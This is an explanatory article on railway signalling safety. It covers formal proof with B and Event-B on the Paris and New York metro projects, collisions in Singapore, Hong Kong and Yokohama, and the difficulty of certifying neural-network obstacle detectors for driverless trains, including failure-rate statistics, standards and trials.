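Siemens protects the translation from B into Ada in a similar way, with two independently written translators. If one translates a condition wrongly, their results should differ. Two teams can still make the same mistake, particularly if both work from the same ambiguous description of the language, but the language at this stage is simple and leaves less room for misreading. Neither the translators nor the coded processor can detect a mistake in the B model itself, because correct translation and execution would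 reproduce it.

### Coded arithmetic for a neural network

A neural network consists largely of weighted sums, which the code can protect. Suppose one unit multiplies *x* by 3 and *y* by −2 and adds the results. With the numbers above, the value is 3 × 5 − 2 × 7 = 1, and the control number is 3 × (−47) − 2 × 2 = −145. The check gives 128 − 145 = −17, which matches the result from the signatures, 3 × 11 − 2 × 25 = −17. Because the weights are fixed after training, a program could compute this signature in advance. If interference changed the weight 3 to 4 in memory, the result would correspond to −6 instead of −17, and the check would detect the change.

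Neural networks usually calculate with floating-point numbers, and rounding destroys the exact relation between a value and its control number. Developers can convert many networks to whole numbers, but these networks still rescale and round results between layers. Many networks also replace negative sums with zero, so the expected signature depends on whether the sum was negative, and the check has to follow a branch for each unit. Metro software has branches too, but a network that examines camera images may go through millions of them per image. Carrying a large control number with every small value would also multiply the amount of calculation.

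A checksum over a whole layer would take less computation, because it adds only one sum. If one unit calculates 3*x* − 2*y* and another *x* + 4*y*, an extra unit can calculate 4*x* + 2*y*, which must equal the sum of the other two. For *x* = 5 and *y* = 7, the results are 1, 33 and 34. The protection is weaker, because if the computer uses yesterday's image by mistake, all three results change together and the check still passes. With floating-point numbers, the engineers would also have to tolerate small rounding differences, which could hide small errors.

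There is thus no mathematical obstacle to detecting most faults in a network's arithmetic, although the protection may require a lot of extra computation. It would ensure that the network on the train gives the same answer to an image as the network the developers tested. In the metros, a proof also connects the code to a specification of the correct answer. Without such a connection, a network can mistake a person in dark clothes for a shadow even when every signature is correct.

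## Platform doors, closed track and other assumptions about the world

The software on line 14 does not have to distinguish people from shadows, because the railway's builders made it very hard for people to get onto the track. They handled several other hazards the same way, by changing the railway so that the software's specification could stay short. Each change adds an assumption to the safety argument, and someone has to keep that assumption true for as long as the line runs.

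### What the software no longer has to recognise

| Change to the railway | What the software no longer has to recognise | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | People and objects on the line | Fences, walls and trackside equipment stay in place |
| Platform doors | Passengers falling from the platform | Doors open only beside a stationary train |
| Train detectors in the track | Trains that don't report their position | Every train triggers the detectors |
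| Stopping when in doubt | The cause of a fault | The brakes work, and a stationary train is safe |

The assumption of a closed track can fail even when no one enters the track. On 13 November 2022, a train on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line hit a metal trackside barrier leaning over the track. Corrosion had broken the barrier's bolts, according to the government notice *Govt receives detailed train report* (2023). A zone controller's map contains trains and switches but no fallen barriers, so the assumption depends on maintenance. The operator, MTR Corporation, inspected all similar barriers on its network and tightened its maintenance rules.

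Detectors in the track pick up vehicles that are not reporting their position, such as a train whose radio or computer has failed. A track circuit detects a train regardless of who built it or what equipment it carries, so the software needs only an occupied-or-clear signal for each section.

Such detection was particularly useful when RATP converted existing lines. RATP had to convert line 1 without closing it, and automatic and manual trains had to share the track for a time, according to CLEARSY's *Analysis of the safety critical software of the PARIS CBTC line 1*. Siemens developed the control software in B, and CLEARSY's engineers re-examined it by rereading the models, the Ada code and the safety documents, checking the rules that Siemens had added to the prover, and running the proofs again.

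Stopping is a safe response to many different faults. A broken track circuit reports its section as occupied, so trains stay out. The software doesn't have to determine whether a train or a broken wire caused the report. An aircraft has no equivalent response because it can't stop in mid-air.

### A door controller for line 13

A platform door that opens when there is no train exposes passengers to the fall it should prevent, so the controller that opens it is also a vital system. On line 14, the trains communicate with the doors over a dedicated link. RATP also wanted to try platform doors on line 13, but it could not modify the trains there. The controller therefore had to detect from the platform alone that a train had arrived, stopped and opened its doors.

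*Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors Control/Command Systems* (Lecomte, 2008) describes how CLEARSY built the platform door controller. RATP's first idea was to point two laser rangefinders at the platform edge and use two independent image-recognition programs. CLEARSY abandoned this idea because it judged that developing two independent programs that agreed with each other was too risky in the time available. It installed microwave, infrared and laser sensors instead, and the controller checks their signals for a particular sequence. Engineers can write such a sequence down as a rule, which they could hardly do for how an opening door looks in an image.

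The B models had 3,500 lines and about 1,000 proof obligations. The prover handled 90% of these, and engineers proved the rest in two days. CLEARSY first proved that the system as a whole could never open a way from the platform or the train onto the track, then added the chosen sensors to the same model and proved the same property again.

These models assumed that the sensors worked undisturbed. A separate safety team therefore calculated how often outside disturbances might mislead the controller, using RATP's records where they existed and estimates elsewhere. RATP and CLEARSY then tried the doors on three platforms for eight months. If disturbances had proved frequent enough to push the system below SIL 3, the required safety integrity level, CLEARSY would have had to redesign the controllers.

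The controllers handled about 96,000 trains without a fault. This alone is weak evidence that they meet SIL 3, which allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, because three platforms over eight months give only about 17,500 hours. The trial was a much better test of the assumptions, because disturbances happen often enough to be counted.

### Arguing that a derailment is impossible

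CLEARSY set out to prove that the software, signals, brakes and staff on New York's Flushing line together keep trains apart. Thales supplied the line's train control system. CLEARSY's work lasted from November 2010 to December 2012 and took several person-years.

The team used Event-B, a variant of B that describes a system as a set of events, such as a train moving or a timer running out. Developers choose a property and prove that no event can violate it. Most of the work comes earlier, when the team looks for why the property is true. They go through scenarios that might end in an accident, ask the designers what would prevent each one, and write down the assumptions behind the answers.

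Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *Métro de New York CBTC Flushing*, demonstrate this with a signal that protects a switch. Suppose the line's operator cancels a train's route and wants to move the switch. The signal turns red, but a train may already be too close to stop. The property to prove is that the switch never unlocks for a train that has passed, or is about to pass, the signal. The argument needs several assumptions:

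- A train whose driver sees the red signal stops within a known distance and a known time, and then stays where it is.
- The driver can see the signal from further away than that distance.
- The approach zone, a stretch before the signal in which equipment detects trains, is also longer than that distance.
- If a train is in the approach zone when the operator cancels the route, the switch stays locked for longer than the stopping time.
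- The switch stays locked while equipment detects a train beyond the signal.

Suppose trains need at most 200 metres and 25 seconds to stop. The signal is visible from 300 metres, the approach zone is 250 metres long, and the lock lasts 30 seconds. If a train is 280 metres away when the signal turns red, the train stops at least 80 metres before the signal, so the switch can move at once. If the train is 100 metres away, it may pass the signal, but it will have stopped within 25 seconds, while the switch is still locked. If it has stopped beyond the signal, the equipment there detects it and keeps the switch locked.

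The argument fails if the approach zone is only 150 metres long. A train 180 metres away is then outside the zone, so the switch unlocks immediately, but the train may run 20 metres past the signal. The team keeps such scenarios to justify each assumption, in this case the one about the zone's length.

Once the assumptions are this precise, engineers can compare them with the real track. Sabatier and Burdy point out that two of them are slightly false. A driver loses sight of the signal shortly before the front of the train reaches it, and the equipment beyond the signal detects the train only shortly after it has passed. If a train is standing in this gap when the operator cancels the route, the driver can't see the signal turn red and the equipment hasn't detected the train. The lock then expires, and the driver may set off towards an unlocked switch. Some CBTC systems therefore treat a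 train that stands there too long as having lost its position.

### Protection zones on the Flushing line

For collisions, the team defined a protection zone for every train at every moment. It had to prove three things about these zones:

- Each train is inside its zone, and its brakes alone would keep it there if the zone stayed the same.
- A zone contains only locked switches and no obstacle other than the train itself.
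- No two zones overlap.

Without the words "its brakes alone", the definition would also be satisfied by a train that stopped at the edge of its zone because it had hit the train in front.

The extent of the zone depends on how the train is running. For a train under CBTC, it runs from a little behind the rear, in case the train rolls back, to the end of the train's movement authority. A manual train may have no movement authority. In New York, trackside devices called trip stops apply the brakes of a train that passes a red signal, so a manual train's zone extends to the furthest point the train could reach before a trip stop brought it to a halt.

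These three properties are the invariant, so the team had to prove that every permitted change to a zone preserves them. Releasing track behind a train is fairly simple, because the train can't return there. Shortening the zone in front is harder, because the train may no longer be able to stop before the new limit. The signalling may shorten the zone only if the zone controller confirms that the train will respect the new limit, or if the train would have had enough time and distance to stop.

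As in the software projects, establishing what to prove took the most work. Half of the effort went into finding this argument and writing it in ordinary language. Modelling and proving it in B took a third, and writing up and reviewing the results took a sixth. The team spent an average of four hours every two weeks on conference calls with Thales and the operator, New York City Transit.

Much of the reasoning was finished before the formal proof, but translating an argument into B always changed it, usually because an assumption turned out to be ambiguous. More rarely, the proof exposed a real gap. One concerned a train that rolls backwards at first while its motors are still pulling, just before the emergency brake takes hold. In very specific cases, this could make the braking calculation wrong. The slopes on the actual line probably prevented this, but until then nobody had noticed the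 case or checked the slopes for it.

### Books of assumptions

The main product of the Flushing project was a set of five documents that list everything the proof takes for granted. Sabatier and Burdy call this a collection of system verifications, and CLEARSY also uses the name "book of assumptions". Some typical entries are:

- The slopes in the database match the real ones within stated limits, since a slope can double the stopping distance.
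- The emergency brake is stronger than the pull of the steepest slope.
- The two axles that measure speed don't slip at the same time.
- No train is shorter than a stated minimum, and none appears in the middle of the line.
- After a breakdown, a driver who restarts a train manually drives on sight as far as the next signal.

For each assumption, the documents explain what it means, who can confirm it and what could happen if it were false, so the operator can recheck the list after a change to the line without reading any B. The list also brings together matters that different specialists normally handle. For example, slopes concern the track engineers, and the last entry depends on how the operator trains its drivers.

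Some assumptions can only be very probable. Sabatier and Burdy argue that if collisions have to be rarer than one in a billion hours, each assumption must fail at least that rarely. The limit for a single assumption may have to be stricter. If 50 assumptions each failed once in a billion hours, and each failure could cause a collision, the total collision rate could be 50 times too high. The proof identifies the assumptions, but engineers still need conventional failure studies to show that they hold often enough.

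The Flushing proof went down to the algorithms, including how the onboard computer counts wheel pulses and allows for slopes, but it excluded the computer code and the software's representation of the track. A coding error could therefore still violate one of the proof's assumptions. Proof with B covers that lower level, so the two kinds of proof can be combined if one proves the properties that the other assumes.

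CLEARSY reused the Flushing models for a second New York project, which ran from November 2013 to July 2015 and took less than half the work of the first. The second project covered CBTC systems from any supplier that follow New York City Transit's common interface specifications. The team couldn't examine designs that did not exist yet, so it had to assume more. It wrote down the properties each supplier would have to demonstrate for its own equipment.

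### Octys and the cost of stopping

RATP asked for a similar proof of Octys, the CBTC system it had been installing since 2010 on Paris lines with drivers. RATP can buy the parts of Octys from different suppliers. Even if each part met its own requirements, the combination could still be dangerous, and RATP, as the integrator, would probably be responsible. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) describes the project while it was still under way.

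Two of their examples concern functions that exist because stopping in every doubtful situation would disrupt the service. In the first, a track circuit has failed, and reporting its section as occupied is safe but holds up every train behind. Octys therefore lets the interlocking treat a section as free if either the track circuit or the zone controller's tracking of trains shows that it is clear.

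With this backup, the interlocking takes longer to detect that a train has entered a section. A relay alone passes on the information in about 200 milliseconds, and the backup adds time for messages and calculations. If the delay is too long, a short, fast train could leave one section before the interlocking registers it in the next. The interlocking would then briefly detect no train in either section, and a switch in front of the train could unlock.

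Let *Tmax* be the longest delay before the interlocking sees a newly entered section as occupied, and *Tmin* the shortest delay before it sees a section as free once the train has left. The next section must count as occupied before the previous one counts as free. Since the rear of the train leaves the first section one train length after the front enters the second, this requires:

Tmax − Tmin ≤ shortest train length / highest speed

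A train 75 metres long takes 3.75 seconds to travel its own length at 20 metres per second. If *Tmin* is zero and *Tmax* is 3 seconds, the condition holds. If *Tmax* is 5 seconds, the train could disappear for 1.25 seconds.

The values used in Octys satisfied the condition, but the documents contained neither the condition nor the argument for it. Someone could therefore have later shortened the trains or slowed the communication without realising that this affected the switches.

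The second example starts with a signal that turns red, either because a train has just passed it or because someone has cancelled the route. Position reports are slightly out of date, so the zone controller can't always tell which has happened. Octys waits before braking, because braking at once, though safe, would also stop trains that had passed the signal normally. The proof gives the latest moment at which the controller can order the train to brake and still have it stop before the switch unlocks. Suppliers need this figure because a longer wait means fewer unnecessary stops.

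The team also checked its own models by removing assumptions one at a time, which should make the proof fail. If a proof still succeeds without an assumption the argument depends on, the model doesn't express the argument properly. A function described in some distant part of the documents could still bypass the proved mechanism. Déharbe and colleagues know no way to rule this out except to go through every section of every document, which they did.

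### Three collisions on automated lines

Three collisions between 2017 and 2019 give some idea of which failures this approach could have prevented. In all three, equipment let trains move when information was missing. None came from a wrongly entered track description like the one at La Milesse. Nothing in the official accounts suggests that engineers had formally proved any of the systems involved, so the accidents are not evidence about how proved software fails.

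| Accident | Staff on board | Missing information | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo Koon, Singapore, 2017 | Drivers | The protected space around a train | Interface with the old signalling, and software logic that did not allow for it |
| Tsuen Wan line, Hong Kong, 2019 | Drivers | The conflict between two routes | Code, after an incomplete requirement |
| Kanazawa Seaside Line, Yokohama, 2019 | None | The direction of travel | A broken wire, and the interfaces between devices |

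On 15 November 2017 a train with a driver, running in automatic mode, hit a train standing at Joo Koon station in Singapore. *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) gives the number of injured as 37. Bernama's *Train was run inadvertently without software protection* (2017) reported from the first findings that the standing train had lost its "bubble", the protected space that the CBTC system keeps around each train, when it passed a faulty signalling circuit. The system then registered the six-car train as a three-car one, according to Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*. The second train stopped 10.7 metres behind it, then moved forward and hit it.

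The line was running old and new signalling side by side. The motoring magazine Torque reported that a circuit at a switch was incompatible with the new system. Khaw attributed the root cause to the software logic, which could not handle the resulting combination of failures. Khaw (2018), in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, added that the failures had to occur in a specific order, which the supplier, Thales, had not anticipated. The control centre and the drivers didn't know that a train could lose its bubble, so they had no reason to switch to manual driving.

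The Flushing proof depends on track really being free whenever the zone controllers count it as free, and that property failed here. Anyone trying to prove it for Singapore would have had to ask whether old equipment could make a train's bubble disappear. But the proof would have helped only if the team had included the old circuits or recorded an assumption about them that somebody then checked. Thales had also supplied the Flushing system, but it adapts its software logic to each metro, as Khaw later told Parliament, so the New York assumptions would have needed checking again.

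The Hong Kong collision happened at 2.44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, during a drill with 34 trains and no passengers. The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) investigated it and published its findings in *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019). Staff were practising what to do if a zone controller and its backup both failed. The new system had a third controller for this case. The designers did not copy all of the first two controllers' data to it, so that whatever had disabled them would not disable it too. The third controller was supposed to rebuild the missing data itself, including the data that prevent two trains from entering the same crossover.

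Because of a programming error made in July 2017, the third controller never rebuilt the crossover data. Two trains entered the crossover at Central station at the same time, and one hit the other at 19 km/h. The driver of the train that hit the other had pressed the emergency button, but too late. The design documents listed some of the data that the third controller would not receive but omitted the crossover data, so nobody tested whether the controller rebuilt them. After the accident, EMSD simulated the same situation with the same software and got the same collision, so testing this case beforehand would have revealed the error.

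A proof that the code matched the documents might have missed the error, since the documents did not mention the requirement. An invariant requiring every crossover on the line to have an entry in the conflict data would have been more effective, because a controller that took over without those entries would violate it and the proof would fail. The operator's own panel, whose finding Tang (2019) reproduces in *18 march 2019 twl mtr crash report*, identified a related mistake. Nothing in the software stopped the third controller from taking charge while the protection was missing. If that controller had refused to take over, the trains would have stopped.

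The Kanazawa accident is the only one of the three on a line without drivers. On 1 June 2019 a train at Shin-Sugita station set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track, injuring 17 of its 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The buffer was designed for impacts at up to 10 km/h, but the train had reached 25 km/h. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces the accident to a wire that had rubbed against a metal edge until it broke.

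One wire carried the signal for the motors to run outbound, and another carried the signal to run inbound. When neither signal was present, the motor controller kept the last direction it had stored. The outbound wire broke during an earlier outbound trip, so the train kept running outbound. At the far end of the line, the inbound signal changed the stored direction, and the train returned normally. When it was due to leave Shin-Sugita again, the outbound signal didn't reach the controller, so the motors ran inbound.

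Several checks failed to stop the train. The ground equipment confirmed the direction before departure, but the train reported it from a different wire, which was intact. The designers had chosen that wire because the original arrangement would have reported a mismatch whenever a train reversed slightly to correct its stopping position. The reverse-running detector needed a valid signal from one of the two direction wires, and neither had one. The overrun protection relied on an antenna in the car that should have been at the front. Because the train was running backwards, this antenna reached the protected section only after the other end had hit the buffer.

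The motor controller and the direction circuit had each worked well on other trains. Earlier trains on this line used a similar circuit, but their motor controllers did not store the direction, so a broken wire would have kept them from moving. The danger came from the combination, and the companies disagreed about who should have examined it. The operator believed the vehicle manufacturer was responsible for the whole train, while the manufacturer believed each device maker was responsible for its own device's safety. A book of assumptions would have had to specify who confirms that the motors always receive a direction. Japan's six other operators of this type of driverless line did not rely on that assumption. Their equipment compares several sources of information about the direction, and the train does not move if the sources differ.

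## Why a neural component lacks the specification that proof needs

*Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) explains that a driverless train on a main line, with its level crossings and open platforms, has to detect obstacles itself. It may also have to read signals. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues write in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, a paper from the French rail safety authority (EPSF), that fully automatic metros rely on special trackside equipment, whereas autonomous trains are supposed to run on unmodified existing lines. Software that interprets images then has to replace the metros' fences and platform doors.

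### From detectors to pixels

The Roissy developers could precisely define an occupied block because their inputs already had a fixed meaning. A detector either sensed a train or didn't.

A camera supplies only brightness values. Suppose engineers try to specify an obstacle detector in the same style:

image ∈ PERSON ⇒ emergency brake = TRUE

PERSON is the set of all images that show a person on the track. A proof needs a definition of this set, and nobody has a good way to write one. Engineers can't list its members, because even grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades have about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. A rule about shapes, such as "an upright object between one and two metres tall", includes signal posts and leaves out a child who has fallen over. Engineers could define PERSON as the images in which a human observer would recognise a person, but this definition relies on the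 observer's judgement, which isn't available in a proof.

They could also use physics to define PERSON as the set of all images that the camera might record while someone is on the track. This would take a model of bodies, clothes, weather and light, and even a perfect model would not be enough. On an unlit line at night, the camera may record the same black image whether or not somebody is on the track. If PERSON includes that image, the train has to brake whenever it is dark, but if PERSON excludes it, the specification allows the train to hit somebody. No set of images separates the dangerous scenes from the safe ones, because both can produce the same image.

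Refinement therefore cannot start. A trained network is something like a concrete model, because it is a long series of simple calculations, but the developers have no abstract model to compare it with.

Engineers can still treat the network as a sensor, with a contract that it reports a person whenever one is on the track. They can then prove the braking logic as in a metro. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) divides the work on driverless freight trains in this way. It treats conventional methods as sufficient for the train's reaction to a reported obstacle, but not for the detection itself. The hard part is finding out how often the network fails to meet the contract.

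### Training data as a requirement

Developers train an obstacle detector on images that people have labelled. These images are not an adequate specification, because developers also want right answers for other images, and the labelled ones don't define those. Suppose the specification requires the right answer for each of a million labelled images. A program that stores those images with their labels and answers "clear" to any other picture satisfies it. A developer could prove this program correct, yet it would miss practically every person it encountered.

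Thomas and Conrad (2025) explain in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that when data define the task implicitly, engineers can't trace a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it. Engineers also lose a common measure of how thorough testing is, the share of the code that the tests run. Dollé's toy braking program had seven branches, so a tester needed at least seven cases to run them all. A network's code has very few branches, so a single random image can run most of it while testing almost nothing.

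Thomas and Conrad discuss a partial remedy, dividing the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the system may run) into many small ones. One might be "adult standing on straight track in daylight rain". Five kinds of weather, four of light, six track layouts and ten kinds of obstacle would give 1,200 combinations, and developers could check that each has enough training images and good test results. This would expose gaps such as a lack of images of children at night. But the requirement for each small domain still contains an undefined word like "adult", so engineers can test whether the system meets it but can't prove that it does.

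Some properties of neural networks can be proved, for example that small changes to an image don't change the output. These proofs show that the network's outputs are consistent with each other, but not that they match what is on the track.

### Three divided by the failure rate

If engineers can't prove that a detector is right, they can try to measure how often it is wrong. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the test must be so long that a detector with rate *r* would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

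e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

The table below applies this to the safety integrity levels. The limits come from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Alstom engineers, except in the first row, which uses Dollé's stricter figure for SIL 4. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 20 hours a day.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Level | Hours without failure | Time for 1,000 trains |
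|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4, Dollé's figure | 3 billion | 411 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4, upper limit | 300 million | 41 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3, upper limit | 30 million | 4 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2, upper limit | 3 million | 5 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1, upper limit | 300,000 | 15 days |

One failure during the test raises the amount of testing required from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*. The metros' vital software, which engineers had proved, never had to pass such a test.

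Most of these hours would also be wasted, since a detector can't miss an obstacle on an empty track. Testers can save time by staging encounters. If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the detector misses one in 1,000, the detector fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, the limit for SIL 3. About 3,000 encounters without a miss would be enough to show that miss rate, and a determined company could stage that many. But the SIL 3 claim would then also assume that real obstacles are as rare as supposed and that the staged ones are as hard to see as real ones.

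Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, far short of what a SIL requires. The comparison is loose, because accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, while a SIL limits failures per hour. Still, if the detector in this example missed one obstacle in 100, it would fail ten times as often as SIL 3 allows.

### Correlated scenes and retraining

The formula counts independent trials, and successive camera images are far from independent. Suppose testers film 100 encounters and take 100 images of each. If the correlation between images of the same encounter is 0.9, the usual correction for clustered samples gives the equivalent number of independent images:

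10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.9) ≈ 111

If the detector misses nothing, 10,000 independent images would support a miss rate below 0.03%, but 111 would support only a rate below 2.7%. The encounters may also resemble each other, with the same volunteers wearing the same jackets on the same stretch of line. The test gives no information about conditions that never occur in it, so a summer test of any length can't show how the detector performs in low sun on snow.

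Retraining weakens the evidence further because it can change numbers throughout the network, so the hours already driven were driven by a different program. If the 1,000 trains received a new version every six months, each version would run for about 3.65 million hours. Even a perfect record would then support only a rate below 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the SIL 2 range. Engineers could argue that much of the old evidence still applies, but they would have to show that the new version hasn't become worse at anything. When developers change a B model, by contrast, they can replay the saved proofs and see which ones fail.

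Freezing the network avoids this problem, but the railway keeps changing, so the training images eventually stop matching the line. Boucault and colleagues mention ageing sensors, a differently tinted windscreen in front of the camera, and a new housing for signal lights. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that retraining may also mean revising the operational design domain, which is slow and expensive.

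### Combining independent detectors

Gleirscher and colleagues try to reach a useful failure rate with far fewer tests. Their target, for freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, is less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which is the limit for SIL 3. They consider SIL 3 strict enough because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. From published performance figures, they conclude that a single learned detector can't reach even this level. Their design therefore pairs a neural network with a conventional image-processing program and reports an obstacle if either does. The full detector has three such pairs.

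Testers group the images that the network identifies as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing. The testers then draw random obstacle images from a large database until they have hit every class at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, and with 100 equally common classes it takes about 519 draws on average. An image that fits no class shows an obstacle that the network misses. If there are too many of these, the developers retrain the network, work out the new classes and repeat the test.

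Gleirscher and colleagues calculate that the complete design would meet the target, and they call it certifiable today. Their calculation depends heavily on the detectors failing independently. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if fog hides one obstacle in 10,000 from both, the pair misses at least one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence, but it can detect a shared weakness only if the database contains the conditions that cause the weakness.

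### The train driver as a benchmark

Under European Regulation 402/2013, applicants can also justify a vision system by showing that its risk is acceptable. They can follow recognised codes of practice, compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. According to Thomas and Conrad, there are no accepted codes for safety-critical learned systems, and driverless metros are a poor comparison because their track is protected. Explicit estimates have led to requirements from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The remaining possibility is to compare the system with the driver it replaces.

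Tagiew and Balaji (2025) set out the legal case for this in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*. The reference must have similar functions and interfaces and work in similar conditions. Specialists agree that a colour camera is similar enough to an eye. A system with a different kind of input, which presumably includes a laser scanner, must show equal safety in some other way, even if it sees better than a driver.

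Tagiew and Balaji also collect earlier measurements of how far away drivers notice things. These are median distances:

| Object | Distance when noticed | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | German field experiments |
| Car | 300 m | German field experiments |
| Person | 240 m | German field experiments |
| Person or car at night | under 60 m | German field experiments |
| Tree | 60 m | Japanese accident statistics |
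| Fallen rock | 30 m | Japanese accident statistics |

A train braking at 1 m/s² needs 386 metres to stop from 100 km/h, not counting the driver's reaction time. To stop within 240 metres it can be going at most 79 km/h, and within 60 metres at most 39 km/h. At ordinary speeds, a driver who sees a person on the track often can't stop in time. Accident data from an undisclosed European region, covering January 2022 to January 2024, fit this. Drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and only about 12% in all conditions.

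Tagiew and Balaji's main contribution is 711 new measurements of reaction times and distances from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appear about 800 metres ahead. They knew that cubes would appear, and some met eight in about half an hour, so they were probably more alert than a driver who may not see an obstacle for months. The published data also omit how often drivers missed a cube, which is the figure most needed for a safety case.

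The target depends heavily on the measure chosen. Thomas and Conrad report that a simple approach assumes one driver error per thousand hours, which would set a comparatively strict target. Judged against the accident data, a system that prevented a third of collisions in good visibility would do better than the average driver. This would be far easier to demonstrate than a SIL and would not take three billion hours. If a vision system avoided 50 of 100 comparable collisions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60%, just above the drivers' range.

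But the low figure mostly reflects how long trains take to stop, and a system could match it while missing people whom any driver would have seen. A fairer test would show drivers and the system the same scenes and count the obstacles each detects in time to brake. Thomas and Conrad also think the driver benchmark should be reexamined.

### The French authority's conditions

EPSF describes its *Artificial intelligence* (October 2023) as a first collection of thoughts and admits that it has no expertise in machine learning. EPSF writes that conventional software gives the expected result when its rules are complete and are correctly coded and executed. A learned model can apply its rules correctly and still be wrong, because the result also depends on numbers set during training.

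EPSF illustrates this with the boundary between images of a signal that shows "path clear" and all other images. The real boundary is unknown. The chosen type of network may be unable to follow it exactly, the training images may not represent the railway line, and training may stop at a solution that isn't the best available. Boucault and colleagues therefore find a formal demonstration of accuracy "difficult to envisage" and assume that the safety case will have to include statistics.

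The authority sets four conditions:

- The applicant must demonstrate a level of accuracy for each output within a stated scope of use.
- Somebody must monitor whether this accuracy lasts.
- After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the system did. For now, EPSF takes this to mean that learning stops before the system enters service and that the train records the system's inputs.
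- People who rely on the system or investigate it must have the skills and tools to question its output.

EPSF authorises whole vehicles and installations, so the required accuracy depends on how the train responds to each classification. In its example, a detector distinguishes people, animals, trees, rocks and smoke. The train brakes for the first four, but for smoke it speeds up to the maximum permitted speed, since a fire beside the track could spread to a stationary train. Mistaking a tree for a rock is therefore harmless, but mistaking a person for smoke could kill someone. This narrows what the applicant has to measure. EPSF lists as open questions how many tests are enough and how to show that the training images represent the line.

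### Railway standards and the AI Act

According to Gleirscher and colleagues, EN 50128 and its companion standards do not address functions that depend on machine learning. Milburn and Erskine (2019) report that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 explicitly advises against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation at SIL 1.

In November 2023 the European standards body CENELEC replaced EN 50128 with EN 50716, published as *Railway Applications* (2023). The new standard's table of software architecture techniques lists AI and machine learning, and makes no recommendation for or against them at basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1. According to *AI in railway software*, a white paper from the supplier Critical Software, the table amounts to a ban at every SIL. Critical Software has services to sell, but CENELEC evidently also considers the rules restrictive, since it thinks it is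 too early to relax them.

CENELEC explains the problem in a draft amendment to its *Railway Applications*, which it sent out for comment in April 2026. Developers normally break system requirements down into software requirements and then into components, and check each step. With machine learning, CENELEC says, they can't trace requirements down to components in this way, and the training data probably don't represent every possible input. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements. Developers must still use conventional methods for the programs that train and run a network if the network's function has a safety integrity level (SIL).

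Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect the EU's AI Act to classify many railway applications as high-risk, with strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. However, the act affects trains indirectly, because only a few of its articles apply to the group of products that includes rail, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. One of these, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 106*, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under the rail interoperability directive. General high-risk duties follow in December 2027 and August 2028, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). Neither date by itself binds the maker of a train's obstacle detector, whose duties depend on the future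 rail rules.

### Trials up to 2026

The German project safe.trAIn, which ended in March 2025, started with the safety argument and worked towards the train. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the results. The project listed 22 concerns about AI, such as wrong labels and lack of robustness, and tried to show that developers had dealt with each one well enough for a driverless regional train. Its target was a 1% chance of missing an obstacle. About 300 independent encounters without a miss would support that figure.

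The project found suitable methods for many of the concerns, but it could not show that synthetic images represent real ones closely enough, or that the detector is reliable in rare cases. It also did not demonstrate solutions for uncertainty or for changes in the data over time. These gaps are serious because they concern images unlike the training data, where a specification would have helped most. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* reports that the participating testing organisations made only a conceptual assessment. The project validated its driverless system in a virtual test field, not on a railway.

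Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, tested trains on real track in its R2DATO project, which ran from December 2022 to May 2026. One train ran without passengers in mixed traffic between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands, and its trips included coupling and moves between yard and platform. It used stereo cameras and laser scanners to detect signals and obstacles (Europe's Rail, *D38.4*, 2026). In Czechia, the manufacturer AŽD demonstrated the passenger train EDITA on a 24-kilometre line in September 2025. Trials like these show that the equipment works together on a real line, but they are too short to establish a failure rate. Even 100 hours without a missed obstacle would only support a rate below 3 in 100 hours.

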